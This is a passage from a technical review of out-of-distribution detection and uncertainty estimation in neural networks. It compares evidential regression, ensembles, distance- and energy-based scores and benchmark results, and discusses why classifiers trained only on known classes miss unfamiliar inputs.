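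The penalty does not fix this, because it shrinks as $\nu$ falls, and $b$ can fall at the same time to keep the likelihood unchanged. Wherever the labels are noisy, the loss therefore keeps decreasing as $\nu$ approaches zero, where all the variance counts as epistemic. Any larger $\nu$ in a trained network reflects the limits of the network or when training stopped. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) likewise attributes the method's apparent success to how the predicted uncertainties converge during training.

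Related methods for classification predict a distribution over class probabilities, but if the loss averages over that distribution, it is lowest when the distribution collapses to a single point. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, predicting exactly 70% gives an average loss of 0.611, while spreading belief equally over 60% and 80% gives 0.636. This is true whether the network was trained on ten tosses or ten thousand. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that the same collapse occurs for standard evidential losses. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that when these methods do well on practical tasks, they do so despite poor estimates of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*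 (2025) also show that gradients vanish for the examples with the least evidence, so the network can't learn from them. Both add terms to the loss to prevent this.

Defenders of evidential learning reply that it is a useful heuristic rather than an exact measurement. This defence is reasonable for OOD detection, because a detector with a calibration set needs only a ranking of inputs. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that evidential uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. However, the loss does not determine the ranking for inputs outside the training data.

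### Recent comparisons in science and robotics

Particle physicists have found a modified form of evidential regression useful. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) dropped the evidence penalty, which had made results significantly worse, and required $\nu=2a$. This leaves three free outputs for three quantities, so the division between aleatoric and epistemic variance is unique, but it depends on the assumption that $\nu=2a$. The modified method was about as precise as a repulsive ensemble, whose training includes a term that pushes the networks apart.

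Results for ensembles in chemistry are mixed. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) found that ensembles of five networks reduced prediction error substantially on large, smooth datasets, but required five times the computation. On a dataset of acidity constants (pKa), the ensemble had an average error of 0.692, compared with 0.588 for one evidential network. The ensemble's error varied widely across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.263. One bad run raised the average, and the other four had errors between 0.49 and 0.66. The paper also reports that the five networks could not be trained reliably on only 272 molecules. These results all measure prediction accuracy, so they are little evidence of how well either method detects unfamiliar molecules.

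Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data*, split standard regression datasets into ID and OOD inputs by Mahalanobis distance and measured coverage, which is how often the predicted range contained the true value. For a network with a variance head, coverage fell from 100% on ID inputs to 50% on OOD inputs for ship-propulsion data, and from 100% to 73% for power-plant data. A Bayesian mixture of networks kept 100% coverage on both datasets, but its calibration error on the power-plant data was 0.45 even for ID inputs, compared with 0.06 for the variance head. Its high coverage is therefore weak evidence that its estimates were accurate.

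In the robotics paper *CondUQ*, Wang, Wang and Zhan (2026) object that a variance learned separately for each input has no guaranteed relation to the size of the error. Their system sorts inputs into groups of similar quality and fits an error distribution to held-out examples from each group. They tested it on satellite positioning, on estimating a camera's change of orientation and on predicting the next state of an environment, but left OOD inputs for future work.

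### Priors, kernels and Bayesian intervals

All these methods need some assumption to produce a variance where there are no data:

| Method | What determines the variance far from the data |
|---|---|
| Variance head | How the trained network happens to extrapolate |
| Deep ensemble | No explicit prior, but the initial weights and weight decay have a similar effect |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A Gaussian prior on the weights, and the dropout rate |
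| SNGP | The RBF kernel and its length scale, applied to learned features |
| Evidential regression | The normal-inverse-gamma form and the evidence penalty |

The reliability of a Bayesian interval depends on the prior or kernel. Suppose a linear model predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and every training input has $x_2=0$. Noise-free data determine $w_1$ exactly but contain no information about $w_2$, so at the new input (3, 2) the uncertainty in the prediction is twice the uncertainty in $w_2$. If the prior for $w_2$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the 95% Bayesian interval extends 0.39 either side of the prediction. With a standard deviation of 1, it extends 3.9. If the true value of $w_2$ is 1, the prediction is off by 2 and only the wider interval contains the true value, even though the model fits the training data perfectly with either prior.

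An ensemble has the same weakness, even though it has no explicit prior. The gradient for $w_2$ is always zero, so each network keeps its random initial value of $w_2$. The networks' disagreement at (3, 2) therefore depends entirely on the spread of the initial weights. Young proves more generally that, for linear models with more features than examples, the ensemble's variance matches the Bayesian variance only if the initial weights have the same spread as the prior. In simulations with 60 features and 20 examples, the two variances matched only when the spreads were equal.

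In the same example, an ensemble can also be confidently wrong at (100, 0). Every network makes the same prediction there, however far away the training inputs were, because they all model the relation as linear. Rescaling the variance on a calibration set would not help in either case if the calibration inputs, like the training inputs, all had $x_2=0$ and small $x_1$.

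## How the scores compare in benchmarks

Every score relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. Benchmarks test these assumptions on particular networks and image datasets, and the results vary widely across combinations of the two.

### A standard benchmark

The usual benchmark treats one labelled dataset as ID and several others as OOD. OpenOOD v1.5, the suite by Zhang and colleagues, uses this procedure for ImageNet:

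1. Take a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.
2. Compute the OOD score for 45,000 ImageNet validation images, which serve as the ID test set.
3. Compute it for five OOD datasets. The near-OOD ones are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories that should lie outside ImageNet's thousand classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that people checked one by one. The far-OOD ones contain plants (iNaturalist), textures and assorted photographs (OpenImage-O).
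4. Calculate the AUROC for each OOD dataset and average it within each group.

Many scores have settings that earlier papers often tuned on the test images, which inflates results. Zhang and colleagues therefore set aside separate ID and OOD images for tuning. For ImageNet detectors, the OOD tuning images still come from the same collection as one of the test sets, which is more help than a user could expect in practice.

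When OpenOOD v1.5 appeared in 2023, it covered about 40 methods, and none was best on every dataset. These are some of the AUROCs, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
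| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

ASH, which deletes small activations, has the lowest AUROC in the table on CIFAR-10 and the highest on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour score beats the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 but does worse than it on near-OOD ImageNet data.

A more accurate classifier did not necessarily make a better detector. Two transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but had no clear advantage in OOD detection. Changing the training data sometimes helped more. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the study. (This is augmentation during training. The detector still runs each test image through the network only once.)

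Zhang and colleagues also added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the ID test set. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods then fell by more than ten points, because the detectors tended to flag known objects as OOD when their appearance had changed. Standard results therefore overstate how well detectors work where lighting, cameras or image quality vary.

### The CORE comparison

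In March 2026, Yang and colleagues compared 16 existing scores with CORE, their own combination of energy and residual direction. They used five combinations of network and ID dataset, each with eight OOD datasets. The AUROCs, in per cent, include:

| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT | ImageNet, Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
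| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| MDS++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

The nearest-neighbour score drops from 81.5% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 to 44.8% on the ImageNet ViT, which is worse than chance. Most of the drop occurs because the detectors had the whole training set as reference data on CIFAR-100 but only about 1% of it on ImageNet. With the full training set, the score reaches 77.8% on the ViT. Using the full-data results for all three ImageNet networks raises its average across the five settings from 72.7% to 81.1%, slightly above the average for energy, which needs no reference data.

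The same substitution changes the overall winner. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbour score, averages 80.5% in the main comparison. With full data, its average is 85.8% and its lowest result is 82.4%, both better than CORE's 85.3% and 80.8%.

ComboOOD leads on CIFAR-100 because of its results on a few far-OOD datasets. One is a resized set of scenes called LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because visible artefacts make detection trivial. Without LSUN, ComboOOD still leads on the ResNet-18, averaging 86.1% to CORE's 81.5%.

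Yang and colleagues chose the settings, data budget and baselines for the test of their own method, CORE. Their results are good evidence that CORE works well when reference data are scarce. It also stores only about 8 MB for ImageNet, compared with about 10 GB for a nearest-neighbour index of the full training set. The results don't establish that CORE is the best score when data and memory are plentiful.

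### Whether the network matters more than the score

Differences between networks can be larger than differences between scores. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports average AUROCs for five scores on one ImageNet ViT, ranging from 88.9% for the softmax baseline to 94.3% for Mahalanobis distance. Energy averaged 94.1% on that network but only 71.7% on DeiT, a similar transformer with a different training recipe. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 92.6% on the ViT, so its poor result in the CORE comparison does not hold for all vision transformers.

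*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) studies this dependence in more detail. The May 2026 revision compares 20 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned ViT. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and two versions of CIFAR-100. A separate image model sorts the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups.

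Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier accept inputs in order, starting with the least suspicious, and track the risk of error as the accepted share grows, instead of using AUROC. A good score puts inputs from unknown classes last, which keeps the average risk low. They then rank the scores in each experiment and test whether differences in average rank could be due to chance. They report groups of scores that the test cannot distinguish from the winner, which is more informative than naming one winner based on a tiny difference.

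On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were most often in the winning group for near-OOD data. For far-OOD data the usual winners were:

- CTM, which measures the angle between an input's features and the class means
- fDBD, which measures distance to the decision boundaries
- NNGuide, which multiplies energy by similarity to the nearest neighbours

On the ViT, no family of scores dominated near-OOD detection. Scores that measure the part of the features outside their main directions did best on far-OOD detection.

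They relate these changes to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class cluster tightly around the class mean, and the means line up with the classifier's weight vectors. Scores that use class means or boundaries tended to do better in networks with stronger collapse. Networks with similar geometry also tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.68.

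The paper concludes that the learned representation matters more than the design of the score. Its results clearly show that the best score depends on the network, but they do not measure how much of the variation in performance comes from the representation and how much from the score. The study also covers only small and medium-sized datasets.

A more practical result is a method for choosing scores without OOD data. It uses eight measurements of neural collapse from a trained network, the ID dataset, and the expected type of shift to predict which scores will be in the winning group. After training on VGG-13 models, the method produced shortlists of about four to six scores for ResNet-18 models. The average gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 20 was 0.39 on far-OOD data and 1.02 on near-OOD data, compared with 2.40 and 2.07 for always using CTM.

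This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best-performing score on it, while each alternative strategy selects just one score. A user without OOD data would not know which score on the shortlist was best. A random shortlist of the same length would have been a fairer baseline. The predictor also remains untested on transformers, where the winning scores differed most.

### Tests that include augmentation or learned variance

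Comparisons that cover distance, energy, augmentation and learned variance on the same networks are hard to find. The CORE comparison and the study by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include neither an augmentation score nor a predicted variance. This is partly because variance heads are used mostly in regression, while the standard benchmarks use classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues included two methods that use transformed images. Rotation prediction had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 among methods trained without outliers, but on CIFAR-100 it reached only 76.4%, compared with 80.3% for the softmax baseline. CSI, a contrastive method that also uses rotations, had a near-OOD AUROC of 89.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 its far-OOD AUROC was 66.3%, and its network classified only 61.6% of ID images correctly, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training. They lacked the computing resources to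 train CSI on ImageNet.

The closest equivalent to learned variance in the benchmarks is a network with an extra output that learns how confident the prediction should be. Its near-OOD AUROC was slightly better than the softmax baseline's on CIFAR-10, at 89.8%, but more than five points worse on ImageNet, at 70.7%. These results are only indirect evidence about variance heads, because learned confidence is not the same as variance.

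*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) tests 22 scores, including Monte Carlo dropout, on images of marine plankton. The near-OOD inputs were 26 less important kinds of organism, and the far-OOD inputs included bubbles and debris. ViM, which combines energy with residual length, did best, especially on far-OOD images. The paper reports each score on whichever of nine networks it performed best with, which nobody could choose in advance without OOD examples.

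*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, October 2026) combines energy with two other scores. One compares the network's predictions for an image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. The other estimates the smallest change in the features that would bring them to a boundary between classes. On images altered to fool the classifier, the combination had a higher average AUROC than 15 other scores on all four ImageNet networks. The attacks did not target the detector, so the results give little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. The main result also doesn't show how much comparing the copies contributed.

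A related approach alters the network instead of the image. Balachandran (2026) tested a detector that switches off random attention heads in a transformer and measures how the output changes (*Decodable but Not Detectable*). The detector needs 26 passes per input, yet it did worse than a plain Mahalanobis score in 10 of 12 settings with images, text and scanned documents. In the other two, either its lead was small or its AUROC was below 60%.

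### Vision-language models, language models and medical images

CLIP is a model trained to match images with written descriptions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a list of class names, with no training on that list. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, CLIP was clearly better than an ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, was better in every test with a simple classifier added on top.

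More recent methods compare the image with unrelated words as well as the class names. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 95.0% on four OOD datasets for a large CLIP model, compared with 94.8% for the earlier method NegLabel. Average FPR95 fell from 23.8% to 21.6%.

These figures are hard to compare with those for ordinary classifiers, because CLIP was trained on a very large set of web images that probably included many of the "unknown" objects. In that case, the test measures whether an object is missing from the list of class names, not whether it is unlike the training data. *ICONIC-444* (2026) raises the same concern about pretraining and offers 3.1 million images from a specialised industrial setting, which are less likely to appear in web data.

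For language models, a natural score is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a very small language model, on five kinds of unfamiliar text, including tweets and clinical notes. The average AUROC was 77.6% for perplexity, 67.8% for Mahalanobis distance and 65.3% for the nearest-neighbour score. The paper's method, which learns how to combine the vectors for individual words, reached 86.7%. On posts from the forum 4chan, Mahalanobis distance scored 35.3%, well below chance.

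*Trust The Typical* (2026) tested standard OOD scores on detecting unsafe inputs to language models. The energy score had AUROCs between 46% and 59%, close to chance, and the energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores all had FPR95 above 80%. The paper attributes the poor results to the scores, but the task also differs from ordinary OOD detection, because a harmful request can use the same vocabulary and style as a harmless one and so need not be far from normal text overall.

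*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 scores on tissue slides, endoscopy and MRI, and concludes that the scores that do best on everyday photographs are probably poor choices for medical images. In *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), a detector that models the density of the features reached an AUROC of 93.8% on MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, compared with 88.1% for ViM, 87.1% for ReAct and 85.5% for the softmax baseline. The detector used features from all five stages of the network, which may explain some of its lead over scores that use only the last layer.

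### Known objects in OOD test sets

Many images in OOD test sets contain objects from the classifier's training classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets commonly used with ImageNet. The share containing an object from an ImageNet class was 59.5% for a selection of scenes from Places, 41.6% for SSB-hard and 25.6% for Textures, but only 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist.

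Some of these overlaps come from the category names. For example, Places has a category "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as a pole beside a desert road. A ViT recognised the pole with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 failed to recognise it and had low confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly detected OOD.

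A simple calculation shows how much this can distort results. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the OOD images contain known objects, and a perfect detector scores them like any other ID images. It ranks the remaining images above every ID image and does no better than chance on the contaminated ones, so

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

This is about 79% for SSB-hard and 70% for Places. Yet CORE reached 83.1% on SSB-hard and 85.0% on Places with the Swin transformer, and NegLabel reached 93.2% on Places with CLIP. If these are the same selections of images, the detectors must give higher OOD scores to many pictures that contain known objects. That can be sensible when the object is small or partly hidden, but the result then partly measures whether a picture resembles a typical ImageNet photograph, rather than whether it shows a known class.

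Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images of known objects from their sample of Places, a ViT's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with the softmax baseline and by 26.3 points with Mahalanobis distance.

NINCO was built to avoid this contamination, and its results sometimes differ from those on SSB-hard. On the Swin transformer, CORE beat MDS++ by 3.2 points on SSB-hard, but the two tied at 90.9% on NINCO. MDS++ was slightly ahead on the third near-OOD dataset, so CORE's near-OOD lead over MDS++ on this network comes entirely from SSB-hard, the most contaminated of the three.

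Some images in ImageNet's own validation set show an object that belongs to none of the thousand classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* collects these as OOD examples. Because they come from the same source as the ID images, a detector cannot distinguish the two sets by photographic style alone, as it could with NINCO.

### A training class in the OOD set

A more serious error is to label a class as OOD after training on it. Balachandran found this in one version of a benchmark of scanned documents, which labelled memos as OOD. The network had learned to recognise memos, and the detector's reference data included them. The detector's AUROC was 32.6% because it correctly rated memos as typical. After Balachandran removed memos from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC on memos rose to 91.1%, and that of the Mahalanobis score rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

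When this mistake is present, a classifier trained with labels can separate the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, while detectors that use only ID data do very badly. Balachandran deliberately created 20 such errors, and a test for this pattern caught 18 of them, with one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The test flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which is hard for other reasons. The error therefore seems easy to make when splitting a single dataset but uncommon in the usual image benchmarks.

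### Rankings that change between training runs

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same networks repeatedly with different random seeds. A ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, averaging 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the share of house-number images correctly identified as OOD using the nearest-neighbour score varied by 47 points between runs. The score's rank among the seven tested ranged from second to last.

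The ranking was much steadier with CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, where the energy score always came first or second. Choosing different random subsets of the OOD images made almost no difference, so the instability on house numbers came mainly from training.

Changes to the training images had an even larger effect. With random cropping and padding, energy caught 62.2% of house numbers and Mahalanobis distance 43.0%. With MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, energy caught 3.7% and Mahalanobis distance 55.9%. Szyc and colleagues conclude that a suitable choice of augmentation could make almost any score look best when house numbers are the OOD data.

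Some results are more stable. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the nearest-neighbour score and 2.4 points for Mahalanobis distance. Instability also appears outside image classification. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of detectors for unusual graphs, found that the top three detectors changed in two of three comparisons between seeds. In the same study, using test labels to choose which stage of training to evaluate raised the average AUROC by about 5.5 points over taking the final stage.

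Many published improvements are smaller than these effects. Across four ImageNet networks, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average AUROC of 87.1% for its best variant, only 0.75 points higher than using the largest logit. In FPR95, it leads its closest rival, ViM, by 0.39 points. Zhang and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments only once per method, so those results do not show whether a lead of a point or two would hold after retraining.

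## Whether a model trained only on known classes can recognise unfamiliar inputs

No score does well on every combination of network and OOD data. Li and colleagues argue that the failures share a cause that a better formula cannot remove. The usual detectors rely on a classifier trained only to tell known classes apart, and this training does not require it to learn how those classes differ from everything else.

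### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Training a classifier rewards only features that help separate the known classes from one another.
2. An unfamiliar input may differ from the known classes only in other features.
3. Detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain. Neither measurement settles whether the input comes from a different distribution.

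Any score based on the last-layer features $z$ has the form $s(x) = g(z)$. In the extreme case where $z$ has the same distribution for OOD and ID inputs, so does $g(z)$, and the AUROC is 50% whatever $g$ is. Energy and softmax scores have the same limit because they are functions of the logits, which the network computes from $z$.

In practice the two distributions overlap only partly. The word "may" in the second step also means that the argument shows how detection can fail, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

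### What the features contain

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Features common to all animals are enough to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the training task did little to make the network learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

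Li and colleagues also tested four ImageNet networks on three OOD datasets: textures, the plant images from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, in *ImageNet-OOD*, built that dataset from a larger ImageNet collection to test for new classes. For each pairing of network and dataset, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "Oracle", to separate ID features from OOD features. Ordinary detectors never see OOD examples, so they treat the Oracle's AUROC as an upper limit for every feature-based score and call the gap between it and 100% irreducible. On the harder datasets, even the Oracle could not fully separate the two groups.

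A detector can also fail to use information that the features contain. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the Oracle. But the selection used the OOD images and did not transfer to other OOD datasets. On one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of textures and plants.

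Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, provide independent evidence that the training task affects which unfamiliar inputs a detector recognises. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares of varying brightness to new images. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 6.3% lower on average for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the brightest squares.

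Real artefacts gave similar results. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones. Missing the black ink mattered because it also cut the classifier's accuracy by 9 points. Most of the 40 detectors tested did worse on artefacts that did not resemble the lesions. However, some of those detectors do not use the classifier, so training on class labels cannot fully explain the results.

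### Doubt about the label and novelty

Output-based scores have a further problem, because a network can be unsure which label to choose even when the input belongs to a known class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good network should be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues used output-based scores to separate such photographs, which are ID, from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%.

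Networks can also be confident about new classes. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this confusion of new classes with similar known ones the "familiarity trap". An input can cause this confusion even if people see no resemblance to a known class. Output-based scores for ImageNet networks did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures.

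Li and colleagues tested 14 pretrained networks on the same three OOD datasets to measure how common such misses are. The softmax baseline had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the largest logit, the entropy and the energy each averaged more than 60%. Part of this error arises because some test images contain known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found an object from an ImageNet class in about a quarter of the Textures images they inspected. A perfect detector would accept 95% of those, which alone would give an FPR95 of about 24%. But the plant images have very little of this contamination, and a ResNet-50 with the softmax baseline still accepted 70% of them. These averages show that the scores do badly, but the comparison with multi-label photographs gives better evidence of why.

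The paper's language example is weaker. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted about 95% of examples from the SNLI dataset. But SNLI has the same task and three labels, so the model may well answer them correctly. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, FPR95 was between 83% and 88%.

### Training with outliers or an extra class

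Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give uniform predictions on auxiliary outliers, doesn't fully separate novelty from doubt about the label. As before, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that $x$ came from the training data rather than from the outliers, and let $p_k$ be the probability of class $k$ if it did. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the largest probability given by an ideally trained network would be

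$$\pi(x)\Big(\max_k p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

With ten classes, an input that is 90% likely to be in-distribution (ID) but fits two classes equally well scores 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46. An input that is only 40% likely to be ID, but would clearly belong to one class if it were, gets the same score, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.46.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. Training with outliers improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. It also reduced the network's accuracy on altered or newly sourced images of known classes by more than 10%. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide range of unusual images can also lower its confidence on altered images of known classes, such as a blurred dog.

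In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found the same side effect. Slight noise reduced the accuracy of some leading methods by about 15%. They proved a lower bound on the error under covariate shift, and this bound rises as predictions on new classes become more uniform. The bound is informative only if networks of the chosen type can't behave very differently on new classes and on altered images of known ones. Their method trains separate measures of uncertainty for the two kinds of shift. In their tests, it detected new classes better than the earlier methods without losing accuracy on altered images. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to be a flaw of particular training methods, but it is still necessary to choose outliers that resemble future inputs.

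An extra "other" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often left out hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two kinds of object are a very small sample of everything else, so the experiment shows the effect of poor examples and doesn't test how well a broad collection would work.

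### More data and larger models

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, is also different from uncertainty about whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). With unlimited in-distribution data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist. To test this, they fitted a Bayesian final layer to ImageNet features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the layer's uncertainty shrank and its OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary layer.

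This result depends on a model whose parameters the ID data can fully determine. In the earlier linear example, every training input had $x_2 = 0$, so more of the same data would not reduce the uncertainty about $w_2$. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel also keeps almost all of its prior variance far from the data, however many examples it has, though this doesn't help when the network maps dogs to the same features as cats. Lower uncertainty is not a problem by itself, because the threshold can be lowered too. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, a model trained on a quarter of the data had 1.9 times as much dropout variance on unfamiliar rooms as on familiar images, and a model trained on all of it had 1.8 times as much.

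Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more varied data learn more of the missing features. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax baseline's FPR95 was 83% with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. But the Oracle's AUROC with that DINOv2 model was still more than five points below 100%, and the best ordinary score had a lower AUROC than the Oracle.

Some gains from pretraining arise because the networks have already seen the supposedly unknown classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, the best performers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD images.

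### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A generative model learns the density $p(x)$ of the ID data without class labels, so it avoids the problem of features that only separate known classes. But as with feature densities, the best ranking of inputs depends on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the OOD density, not on $p$ alone.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and the detector flags inputs with low density. The exact ID model, with $\mu = 0$, gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it assigns −2 and 2 the same density. Moving $\mu$ far to the left makes the model fit the ID data very badly, but the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best possible, because the detector then ranks inputs from left to right, as the ratio of the two densities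 does.

Density also depends on how the data are expressed. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. Recording the same data as $y = x^2$ gives the density $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which makes small values look more typical. The ratio $q/p$ does not change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor.

A detailed model can even capture differences that don't help detect unfamiliar inputs. If half the training images show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and half show cats of 10 equally common breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector that scores images by the rarity of their breed would rate every dog as more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help it detect aeroplanes.

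Experiments with real images showed a similar conflict. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a Gaussian model of the features. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the model's estimated covariance with the identity matrix, it fitted ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. Among RealNVP models (networks that compute exact densities) trained on faces, those that fitted better did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 images better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected plants as unfamiliar fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions although it had never trained on them.

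In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that density alone is a poor guide, and defend likelihood ratios as the principled alternative. A ratio requires a stand-in for the unknown OOD distribution $q$, as in the relative Mahalanobis score, so it still relies on an assumption about OOD inputs, though it makes that assumption explicit.

### How much of the error is irreducible

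The Oracle is a linear classifier that uses only last-layer features, so its shortfall is better read as an estimate of the error such a classifier cannot avoid than as the minimum possible error. Suppose ID features form a small cluster and OOD features form a ring around it. A linear classifier does no better than chance, while distance from the centre separates the two perfectly. This extreme case did not arise in the reported comparisons, where the best ordinary score never beat the Oracle. But a non-linear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might have left less error.

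Ambiguous test images may add to a detector's measured errors. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that some images labelled OOD are very close in content to ID images. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. Where the boundary between ID and OOD is arbitrary, some of the detector's apparent errors result from how the images were labelled.

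Independent experiments by Balachandran support the claim about poorly used features more than the claim about missing ones. Balachandran used OOD labels to train a linear classifier on measurements of how a network's features change when attention heads are switched off. Its AUROCs were between 87% and 100% in 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. Detectors that used only ID data could not match it. For scanned scientific documents, for example, the labelled classifier reached 95.9% and the best of three ID-only detectors 86.2%. The information was usually present, but ID data alone was not enough to find it. Balachandran regards the two papers as complementary.

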